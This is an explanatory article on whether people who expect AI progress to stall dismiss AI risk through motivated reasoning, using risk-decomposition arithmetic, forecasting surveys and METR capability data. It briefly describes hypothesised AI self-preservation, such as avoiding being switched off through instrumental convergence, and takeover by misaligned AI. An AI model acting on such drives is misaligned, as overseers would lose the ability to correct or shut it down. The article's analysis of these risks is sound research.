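# Capability skepticism as a basis for dismissing AI risk

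## Expecting AI to stall and dismissing AI risk: what the charge says

Capability skepticism is the belief that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will soon stall, or that current methods will not reach human-level ability. Risk skepticism is the belief that the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is negligible or greatly overstated. Some people hold both, which is understandable because a machine that never becomes very capable seems unlikely to do great harm. Critics sometimes accuse some of these people of reasoning backwards, expecting AI to stall because they don't want to believe in the danger, or don't want the regulation and lost business that might follow from it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true or wants what follows from it.

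The catastrophe in dispute is usually an existential one, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as near synonyms, and proposed keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction. Surveys also define the term differently, so a figure for "AI risk" means little without the wording of the question.

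### Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objection

The accusation is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered nine objections to the idea that machines might think. One, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, and ends with "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." Turing remarked that few people put it so openly, but he thought it affected most people who consider the question at all. He wrote that people like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like that superiority to be necessary, because then humanity cannot lose its "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought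 the objection called for consolation rather than refutation.

Turing described a fear that humans would lose their superior position, not that they would die out, and he thought this fear led people to believe that machines cannot think at all. Capability skeptics today more often say that AI will stop improving or that present methods will fall short. Turing's only evidence for his diagnosis was his acquaintance with people who argued about the matter.

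Turing made this diagnosis but still addressed people's arguments. He linked the popularity of the theological objection (that God gave souls only to humans) to the same wish for superiority, then answered the objection. He explained another family of doubts, that a machine will never be able to do some particular thing, without appealing to any such wish. People have seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose, and they generalize from this poor sample, much as most English children decide that everybody speaks English. The two explanations predict different responses to new evidence. It should sway someone who has generalized from old machines, but it may do little for someone who needs the answer to be no. Turing suspected that people in the grip of the theological and "Heads in the Sand" objections would not be interested in any test.

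### Russell's complaint about his own field

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a modern version of the charge against his colleagues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 magazine article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that the field, faced with the possibility of superhuman machines proving catastrophic, had put much of its effort into "various forms of denial". One form was to say that such machines will never exist. He was surprised to hear this from AI researchers, whose long-term goal had been to build them. His example was a report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, which stated that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". He compared this to a group of leading cancer biologists announcing that they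 had always known there would never be a cure.

According to Russell, the report contained no argument for the claim. He suspected that the main reason for it was "tribalism", an instinct to unite against what looked like attacks on AI. He found it odd to defend the field by predicting that it would fail.

Russell was right to say "suspect", because he had only a sentence without an argument and a guess about why its authors wrote it. The sentence is also milder than his reading of it. Russell took it to mean that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, but it is about a race of robots like those in films, and it is qualified with "probably". He also had a different motive in mind from the one Turing described, since he suspected professionals of protecting their profession, while Turing was thinking of people protecting their sense of human importance. Someone might have one motive without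 the other, so anyone who makes the charge has to say which one they mean.

### Four combinations of belief

A thoughtful person can expect AI to stall or to progress rapidly, and can fear or dismiss the danger in either case, so there is more to discuss than the forecast.

| | Takes AI catastrophe seriously | Thinks the danger negligible or overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to reach human level or beyond | Very capable systems are coming, and nobody yet knows how to control them | Very capable systems are coming, and people will manage to keep them safe |
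| Expects AI to stall | Weaker systems can still do enormous harm, or the stall will end | AI will stay too weak, or too far off, to matter |

People in the same row of the table disagree about conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if AI reaches a stated level of capability. Here, a set of beliefs is coherent if the risk estimate follows from the capability forecast and the conditional risk. The beliefs in each cell can be coherent in this sense.

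The top right cell includes more positions than one might expect from the charge, because several arguments for dismissing AI risk are compatible with expecting highly capable machines. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning whom Russell quotes, holds that machines will not have destructive drives such as self-preservation unless engineers build them in. Russell replies that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Swoboda and colleagues also describe the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI already does.

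The bottom left cell has two ways in. One is misuse. Swoboda and colleagues separate the danger of AI pursuing goals of its own, which typically assumes human-level or superhuman systems, from the danger of people using AI to make weapons, which does not. They cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and easily turned it to generating thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The other way in is to think that a stall would only postpone the problem. Russell himself comes close to this: in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he put the chance that the AI investment bubble will burst at 75 percent, hoped that a crash might buy a decade of respite, and still expected human-level AI in the end. (A crash in the market is not the same thing as a plateau, a lasting halt or marked slowdown in the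 growth of capabilities, though it could bring one about.)

Critics make the accusation only against the position in the bottom right cell. The AI researcher Andrew Ng gave that position its best-known slogan when he compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### Three claims that critics run together

A critic of that last position may be claiming that the capability forecast is wrong, that the skeptic believes it for a bad reason, or that it would not justify dismissing the risk even if it were true. Critics tend to shift between these claims, usually within a paragraph. Each claim needs different evidence, and establishing one does not establish the others.

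Measurements of what AI systems can do and the record of past predictions are evidence about whether the forecast is wrong, but the forecaster's state of mind is not. Experts have been badly wrong in this way before. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told this story in an earlier essay, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, to show how unreliable an authority's claim that something is impossible can be. The story supports that point, but it doesn't establish why Rutherford dismissed the idea, and ordinary ignorance could explain his mistake.

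Someone's bad reason for holding the forecast has no bearing on whether it is true. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief because of where it came from. A researcher who badly wants AI to stall may be right that it will. Both sides can also make the charge, so if an alleged motive were enough to refute a view, hardly any view about AI would be left. Lanier, in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the 2014 piece that Russell was answering, argued that fantasies of AI taking over the world let technologists avoid the uncomfortable political problem of how to stop people from doing harm with cheap devices such as small assassination drones. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said of people who fear the technology that their "fearful minds fill in the details".

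Russell had an argument, not only a suspicion, against the step from "AI will stall" to "so there is nothing to worry about". If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to act, because nobody could say in advance how long a defense would take to build. When to start work on a danger depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. This counts against Ng's "too far off", but less against the view that superhuman AI will never come. The comparison also favors Russell's side, because his asteroid is already on a collision course while AI catastrophe is disputed, and it assumes that early work would be of some use. If Russell is right, someone who sincerely and accurately forecasts slow progress can still draw a bad conclusion from that forecast. This would not show that the forecast is false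 or that wishful thinking produced it.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Forecasts that AI progress would stop in 2025 or 2026 were wrong, at least for work that a computer can check. The most widely cited measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of largely software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. *The most important graph in AI right now*, an early interview with METR's chief executive, put the horizon at about an hour, double what it had been seven months before. METR's plot later showed the horizon doubling faster, every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant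 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a separate METR report from November 2026. That report estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

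Two narrower skeptical forecasts have not failed yet. One is that current methods will fall short of human judgment on open-ended work, and the other is that progress will plateau some years from now. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that its staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33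 and 41 times what the two companies saw in their own work.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount also doesn't always represent the same advance. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

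People who take AI's dangers seriously sometimes underestimate its capabilities too. Ajeya Cotra, who has written for years about the risks of advanced AI and now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model was already at roughly 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative". A forecast that turns out too low is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that its author wanted reassurance.

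Judging the charge first requires working out how far consistency alone would link expecting AI to stall with dismissing AI risk. Surveys, failed forecasts, experiments on motivated reasoning and the parallel with climate skepticism then provide evidence about the rest of the link. The same tests apply to particular people, including worried observers who read too much into each advance. A separate question is whether a plateau would lower the long-run risk at all.

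## How much of the link is simple consistency

Someone who doubts that AI will become very capable has a good reason to worry less about it, so we don't need a hidden motive to explain their lower concern. Two people who disagree only about the speed of AI progress will still report different risks, because they assign different probabilities to the dangerous scenarios. How much their estimates should differ depends on conditional risk, which is the chance of harm if AI does become very capable. People state this much less often than they state when they expect AI to reach a given level.

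### Splitting a risk estimate

To split a risk estimate, list the courses that AI progress might take, worded so that exactly one of them will happen. Multiply the chance of each one by the conditional risk if it happens, then add up the results:

total risk = Σ (probability of scenario × conditional risk in that scenario)

Suppose there are only two scenarios, rapid progress and slow progress. Let p be the chance of rapid progress, R the risk if progress is rapid, and S the risk if it is slow. The total is then pR + (1 − p)S, which is the same as

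total risk = S + p × (R − S)

As p rises from 0 to 1, the total risk moves from S to R. The same change in p moves the total more when R and S are further apart. If R and S are equal, a person's views about the speed of progress don't affect their total risk.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same sum to check forecasts about the US economy. They asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. They also asked for forecasts of growth and employment in each scenario and overall. If someone's overall forecast lay outside the range of their scenario forecasts and they didn't correct it, the researchers discarded the answers. The same check works for catastrophe, because someone who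 puts the risk at 2 percent or more in every scenario can't coherently put the total risk at 1 percent.

### A threefold gap from capability views alone

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides numbers for a worked example, taken from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

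Someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance gets a total of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8 percent. Someone who accepts the same figures but gives rapid progress a 90 percent chance gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2, or 9.2 percent. The second person reports about three times as much risk as the first, although they disagree only about how fast AI will progress. (This leaves out the panel's moderate scenario to keep the sum short.)

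With these conditional risks, different views about capabilities can't produce a gap much larger than that. Even if one person were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their total risk estimates would be 2 and 10 percent. By contrast, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports final estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 of 0.12 percent among skeptical forecasters and 20 percent among concerned ones.

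Experts' actual views about 2030 are also much closer together than 10 and 90 percent. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of economists gave rapid progress a chance of between 6.7 and 20 percent. If we use LEAP's conditional risks and count everything short of rapid progress as slow, their total risk estimates would run from 2.5 to 3.6 percent. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the average LEAP expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance, which would make the total 3.8 percent. (Both surveys asked how a panel of experts would later classify the progress made by 2030, so treating the answers as probabilities of the scenarios is only an approximation.) If two such experts differed tenfold in their risk estimates, their views about progress by 2030 would explain little of the difference.

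The 2 percent figure is compatible with AI being only an assistant in the slow scenario, because that scenario describes AI in 2030, while the risk forecast runs to 2100. An expert can expect a slow few years followed by very capable machines. The panel's previous survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happened at all. In the slow scenario, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent, so nearly all of the 2 percent comes later. Someone who expects AI never to advance much beyond the slow scenario could coherently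 give a lower figure.

Expecting slow progress can also be a consistent reason to worry more about other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of this century's total catastrophic risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median expert attributed about two thirds to AI if progress is rapid, but about 30 percent if it is slow. So a person who expects slow progress and ranks AI below the other dangers combined agrees with the median expert about that scenario.

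These are group medians, and perhaps no single expert holds both of them. In a hypothetical panel of three people, one puts the risk at 2 percent and another at 20 percent, however fast AI progresses, while the third says 1 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The medians are 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress, just as in LEAP, yet speed makes no difference to two of the estimates and a tenfold difference to the third. To find out how much capability views matter to individuals, researchers have to compare each person's two answers before taking a median.

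### When timelines hardly matter

Some people who are very worried about AI think the date of its arrival makes little difference. In a 2022 forum post, a forecaster with the username elifland pointed out that many surveys had asked about timelines or about the chance of existential catastrophe, but apparently none had asked how the second varied with the first. elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, then gave these estimates, without defining AGI:

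| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Conditional risk of existential catastrophe | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

Someone who shared these conditional risks but was certain that AGI would come after 2060 would put the total risk at 45 percent, while someone certain that it would come between 2025 and 2030 would put it at 60 percent, only a third higher. Elifland's summary was that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". The difference of 15 percentage points is larger than the one in the LEAP example, so among people who think like Elifland, earlier timelines would still go with higher risk estimates, but adopting later timelines would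 not make any of them a risk skeptic.

The conditional risk falls so slowly because of how elifland expected humanity to succeed. Elifland gave success a 50% chance, split across three kinds of worlds. Ten percentage points went to worlds where common-sense safety efforts are enough, so extra time matters little. Another 20 went to worlds where hard technical work solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Elifland thought extra time would probably help there, but wasn't sure how much. The last 20 went to worlds where governance and coordination also slow things down. A later date might bring more warning signs, but it might also put developers who don't care about alignment in the lead.

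Another forecaster could coherently expect a much steeper fall. Elifland's question became a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). Its page shows a risk of 50 percent if AGI arrives before 2030 and 15 percent if it arrives between 2060 and 2099. These numbers appear under the heading "My Prediction", so they may not be the community's forecast. Still, anyone who believed these numbers would have good reason to worry much less if they learned that AGI was decades away.

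### The difference between late and never

In elifland's table, AGI always arrives eventually. Someone who thinks it may never arrive has to add a row, with a conditional risk that could be close to zero. If there is a 50 percent chance that AGI never arrives, and no risk in that case, elifland's total falls by half to about 25 percent. This lowers the total much more than any delay in the table does, but it still leaves a great deal of risk.

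To bring the total below 1 percent in this way, a person with elifland's conditional risks would have to be more than 98 percent sure that AGI will never arrive. Believing that it is decades away wouldn't be enough. With a conditional risk of 10 percent, they would have to be more than 90 percent sure, and with one below 1 percent, they wouldn't have to doubt AGI at all. So people who dismiss the danger purely because they expect AI to stall need to be very confident that the stall will be permanent, unless they also think highly capable AI would be fairly safe.

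Consistency may predict a strong or weak correlation, depending on what people think would happen if AI became highly capable. Surveys have to ask about this conditional risk separately, because nobody can work it out from people's timelines and total risk estimates alone.

Research on economists' forecasts shows what can be learned by asking about AI capabilities and their effects separately. Cunningham had argued that disagreement about AI's economic effects is mainly disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They found that about 80 percent of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1 percent came from economists expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and only 0.3 percent from their disagreeing about which scenario would happen. Growth is a very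 different subject from catastrophe, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that a dispute that seems to be about AI capabilities may be mostly about their effects.

### Other innocent reasons for the two beliefs to go together

Capability skeptics may also give lower conditional risks than other people. The formula wouldn't explain that, because the conditional risks are inputs to it, but the difference could have causes other than motivated reasoning.

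One explanation is a general outlook that affects judgments about both AI capabilities and AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made the rapid extinction of humanity seem unlikely. Concerned participants started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Someone who believes that the world changes slowly may expect AI to improve slowly and also expect society to have time to respond if it becomes powerful. Both expectations could be wrong, but the person would have reached them by applying the same rule of thumb, whether or not they liked the results.

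This outlook doesn't have to affect both judgments equally. In the same study, the skeptics and the concerned gave almost identical odds, 90 and 88 percent, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed much more about what such AI would do over that period.

Deference is another possibility. Few people have worked out both a capability forecast and a conditional risk for themselves, and many take them from people they trust. If the experts a person trusts expect slow progress and little danger, the person may adopt both views without connecting them. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which future developments would most change their minds, one of the most informative for each group was whether their peers had changed their views about AI risk. This could be social pressure, but the researchers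 thought it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of surprising new information. Learning from others this way is often sensible, but it means that many people who hold the same pair of beliefs may not have reached them independently.

People may also have encountered different arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21 percent of the AI experts it surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different aims would still share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts also knew the least about such ideas. Unfamiliarity might keep someone's estimate of conditional risk low, but a low estimate could also lead to unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

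### A test based on conditional risk

Researchers can separate consistency from other causes by asking everyone in a survey how likely AI is to reach a certain level of capability, and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. If people with low capability forecasts give about the same conditional risks as everyone else, consistency is enough to explain their lower overall risk estimates. If they also give lower conditional risks, consistency explains only part of the difference, and the rest may come from a shared outlook, deference, unfamiliarity or a motive.

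For example, suppose a skeptic gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance but puts the risk at 1 percent if progress is rapid and 0.2 percent if it is slow. Their total risk estimate is 0.28 percent. The 9.2 percent estimate in the earlier example is about 33 times as high. The two people's disagreement about the speed of progress accounts for a factor of about 3.3, and the skeptic's lower conditional risks account for the other factor of 10.

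Karger and colleagues made this kind of comparison for economic growth. They divided economists into those who gave rapid AI progress an above-median chance and the rest, then compared their growth forecasts on the assumption that rapid progress had happened. For around 2030, the economists who thought rapid progress less likely expected slightly more annual growth than the others, 3.5 percent against 3.3. For around 2050 they expected less, 3.3 percent against 4.0, but the two groups' answers overlapped a good deal. Among AI experts, those who thought rapid progress less likely expected slightly more growth from it around 2050. Overall, people who doubted rapid progress did not consistently expect less growth from it.

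The question about conditional risk has to specify the level of capability precisely. As Karger and colleagues point out, one respondent may imagine progress that only just counts as rapid while another imagines progress far beyond that. A capability skeptic who is told to assume "human-level AI" may picture a weaker machine than an enthusiast does, and so give a lower conditional risk. They would seem to disagree about danger when they still disagreed about capabilities. A more exact definition helps. For its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute specified a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

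Fixing the date is just as important. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in their written explanations for LEAP's ninth wave, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. If so, the same machine would be less dangerous in 2080 than in 2030. People asked only about the risk "if AGI is built" will naturally answer for the date when they expect it. Under the figures on the Metaculus page, which put the risk at 28 percent if AGI arrives in the 2030s, someone who expects it in 2080 would say 15 percent and someone who expects it in 2030 would say 28, although they agree completely about how the risk depends on the date. A better question would ask both of them to suppose that AGI arrives in 2035.

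A person whose estimate of conditional risk remains low after these precautions may still have good arguments for it. They may, for example, share LeCun's view of destructive drives. Whether that view is right doesn't depend on how much AI progress the person expects, and a critic has to answer it before a motive becomes the more likely explanation.

An ordinary conditional risk doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either. Suppose someone accepts a conditional risk of 10 percent but badly wants their total to be below 1 percent. They could do this by persuading themselves that AGI will almost certainly never arrive. Their beliefs would be coherent, and they would pass the test because the wishful thinking would be entirely in their capability forecast.

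## What surveys show about capability expectations and risk judgments

Most surveys about AI don't let researchers compare how capable each person expects AI to become with how dangerous they think highly capable AI would be. Some mix the two beliefs in their questions, some sample only people who are already worried, and others report group averages that hide how individuals combine their views. Where a comparison is possible, people who expect less from AI tend to worry less about it, but the correlation is weak.

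### "Too far away to be worth worrying about"

Severin Field came closest to asking experts directly whether they dismiss AI risk because they doubt AI's capabilities. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied, about one in ten, rated nine statements on a five-point scale. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

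Of these experts, 42 percent agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Only 27 percent agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, and 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.

The statement about AGI being too far away combines a forecast with a judgment that AGI isn't worth worrying about yet. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 and thinks preparation should start now has to disagree with it, just like someone who expects AGI in 2030. Field found that agreement with this statement correlated strongly with other beliefs, but some of that correlation comes from the statement's wording, because anyone who agrees has already said they aren't worried and can be expected to give other unworried answers.

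The statement about existing methods is a purer measure of capability skepticism, because it doesn't mention danger. It is not among the five statements that Field singled out for having the strongest correlations. This is only a hint that it has little to do with views about risk, since the "too far away" statement isn't among the five either. The average answers of different professions give another hint:

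| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers had more faith in existing methods than the other groups did, and they were much more worried. But their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so the group probably had only seven people. Most of them also came from the fellowship program in which Field carried out the survey. Academics and people in industry don't fit a simple pattern, since people in industry were slightly less inclined to call AGI too far away but more inclined to call the risks overstated.

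In the same survey, 77 percent of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure and the 42 percent add up to 119 percent, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 19 percent agreed with both. The 42 percent therefore shouldn't be read as the share of experts who dismiss AI risk. Some of those who agreed with both statements may worry about catastrophes that don't require AGI, and others may find it easy to agree that somebody should be concerned.

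A few of the written answers give capability skepticism as a reason to dismiss the risk. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one expert replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Others did not mention capabilities. One thought the pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, and another pointed to slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

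### Tools and agents

The clearest pattern in Field's results is that experts who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to believe that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the belief that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control with the belief that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These beliefs affect judgments of conditional risk, meaning how dangerous highly capable AI would be if it were built. They have little to do with the pace of progress, so someone could hold the tool view and still expect AGI next year.

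Field also reports that people who hold the tool view tend to prefer "shorter AGI timelines". In debates about AI, a timeline is usually when someone expects AGI to arrive, but Field asked when "we should build AGI", with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. The result therefore shows that risk skeptics want AGI sooner than other people do, not that they expect it sooner. That preference makes sense if they think they could turn it off.

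People who are eager for AGI have a reason to hope that it is safe, so their wishes are relevant to a charge of motivated reasoning. But a correlation between the wish and the belief can't show which caused the other. Field tried to change experts' minds by giving each of them one of four short texts and then asking for their ratings again. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

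*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A capability skeptic could share that preference because of the harms AI already does, so the figure doesn't show how much progress these researchers expect.

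Unfamiliarity with safety research explains only a little of the disagreement in Field's sample. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with the other, which here is about 5 percent. (The 21 percent who had heard of the idea, according to Field's summary, are in the detailed results those who knew it well or fairly well.)

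### Doubting the methods and fearing a catastrophe

An older survey shows that people can be skeptical of AI's methods and still fear a disaster. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. It analyzed answers from 327 people, about 5 percent of those who had published enough to qualify.

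Only 17 percent of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, although 57 percent thought recent work was a significant step toward AGI. The survey let respondents define AGI for themselves. Thirty-six percent found it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected that this comparison was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version.

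Michael and colleagues found that answers to their four questions about AGI and its consequences were all positively correlated. Researchers who saw progress toward AGI were therefore more likely than others to find a catastrophe plausible, as simple consistency would predict. They were also more likely to think that understanding AGI's development, benefits and risks should be a priority for the field. Of the 58 percent of respondents who thought so, 74 percent saw recent progress toward AGI, compared with 37 percent of the rest. These figures imply that about 73 percent of those who saw progress thought understanding AGI should be a priority, as did about 36 percent of those who saw none.

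The researchers also used principal component analysis to find sets of answers that tended to vary together. One set, which they labeled "Concern about Fast Progress", included seeing steps toward AGI and expecting revolutionary social change, but belief in a possible catastrophe was not among its five strongest items. That belief was among the strongest items in another set, "Deep Learning Pessimism", along with the views that much research on explaining AI models is on the wrong track, that most work in the field is of dubious scientific value, and that the field will not do good in future. Each set accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers, so neither describes a large group of respondents. Still, some respondents seem to have feared a catastrophe because they thought poorly of the technology and the people building it.

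The same pattern appears among women, who as a group were more skeptical of the technology and more worried about it. They were less likely than men to agree that a model trained only on text could understand language (37 percent against 58) and more likely to think explicit linguistic structure would be necessary (65 percent against 42). Yet 46 percent of women found an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 36 percent of the whole sample. The women who doubted the methods may not be the same ones who feared a catastrophe.

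### A weak correlation among worried people

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, asked attendees when they expected AGI and how much danger they saw. Fifty-nine people let the organizers publish their answers. The median attendee put the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" at 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The median attendee also saw an even chance of AGI by 2033, where AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy.

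People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between expected date and estimated risk was −0.25, so expected dates account for only about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, and an attendee whose date was one standard deviation later than average would typically give a risk estimate about 6 points below average.

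With only 59 people, even that is uncertain. The usual way to calculate a margin of error for a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = artanh(−0.25) ≈ −0.255, with standard error 1/√(59 − 3) ≈ 0.134

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.48 to 0.01. The data are compatible with a fairly strong negative link and, barely, with no link.

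The wording of the risk question probably weakened the correlation. The question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, and one attendee said that most of their estimate came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. Some excluded futures in which AIs are in charge but human values survive. These differences add variation unrelated to when AGI arrives.

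The choice of people matters more. Nobody gave a date later than 2045, while the median LEAP expert expected AGI around 2050 under a different definition. A correlation shrinks when everyone in a sample has similar values of one of the variables, just as height would hardly predict success at basketball among players who are all about two meters tall. If selection depends only on the expected date, and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the sample is

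r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

where r is the correlation in the wider population and k is the spread of dates in the sample divided by the spread in that population. Suppose the true correlation is −0.6 and the attendees' dates are a third as spread out as everyone else's. The formula then gives −0.24, almost exactly what the survey found. Nobody knows the real value of k, so this doesn't establish that the wider correlation is strong, only that it could be.

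Selecting people who are worried also shrinks the correlation. Suppose two people expect AGI early and put the total risk at 50 and 10 percent, while two others expect it late and put the risk at 25 and 2 percent. The early pair average 30 percent and the late pair 13.5 percent, a gap of 16.5 points. If the person who said 2 percent skips a summit on existential risk because they see little reason to work on it, the only late forecaster left says 25 percent, and the gap falls to 5 points. People who expect AGI late but still work on preventing catastrophe usually think catastrophe is likely if AGI is built, which hides the effect of their timelines on their total risk estimates.

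Even in this group, attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned toward spending less.

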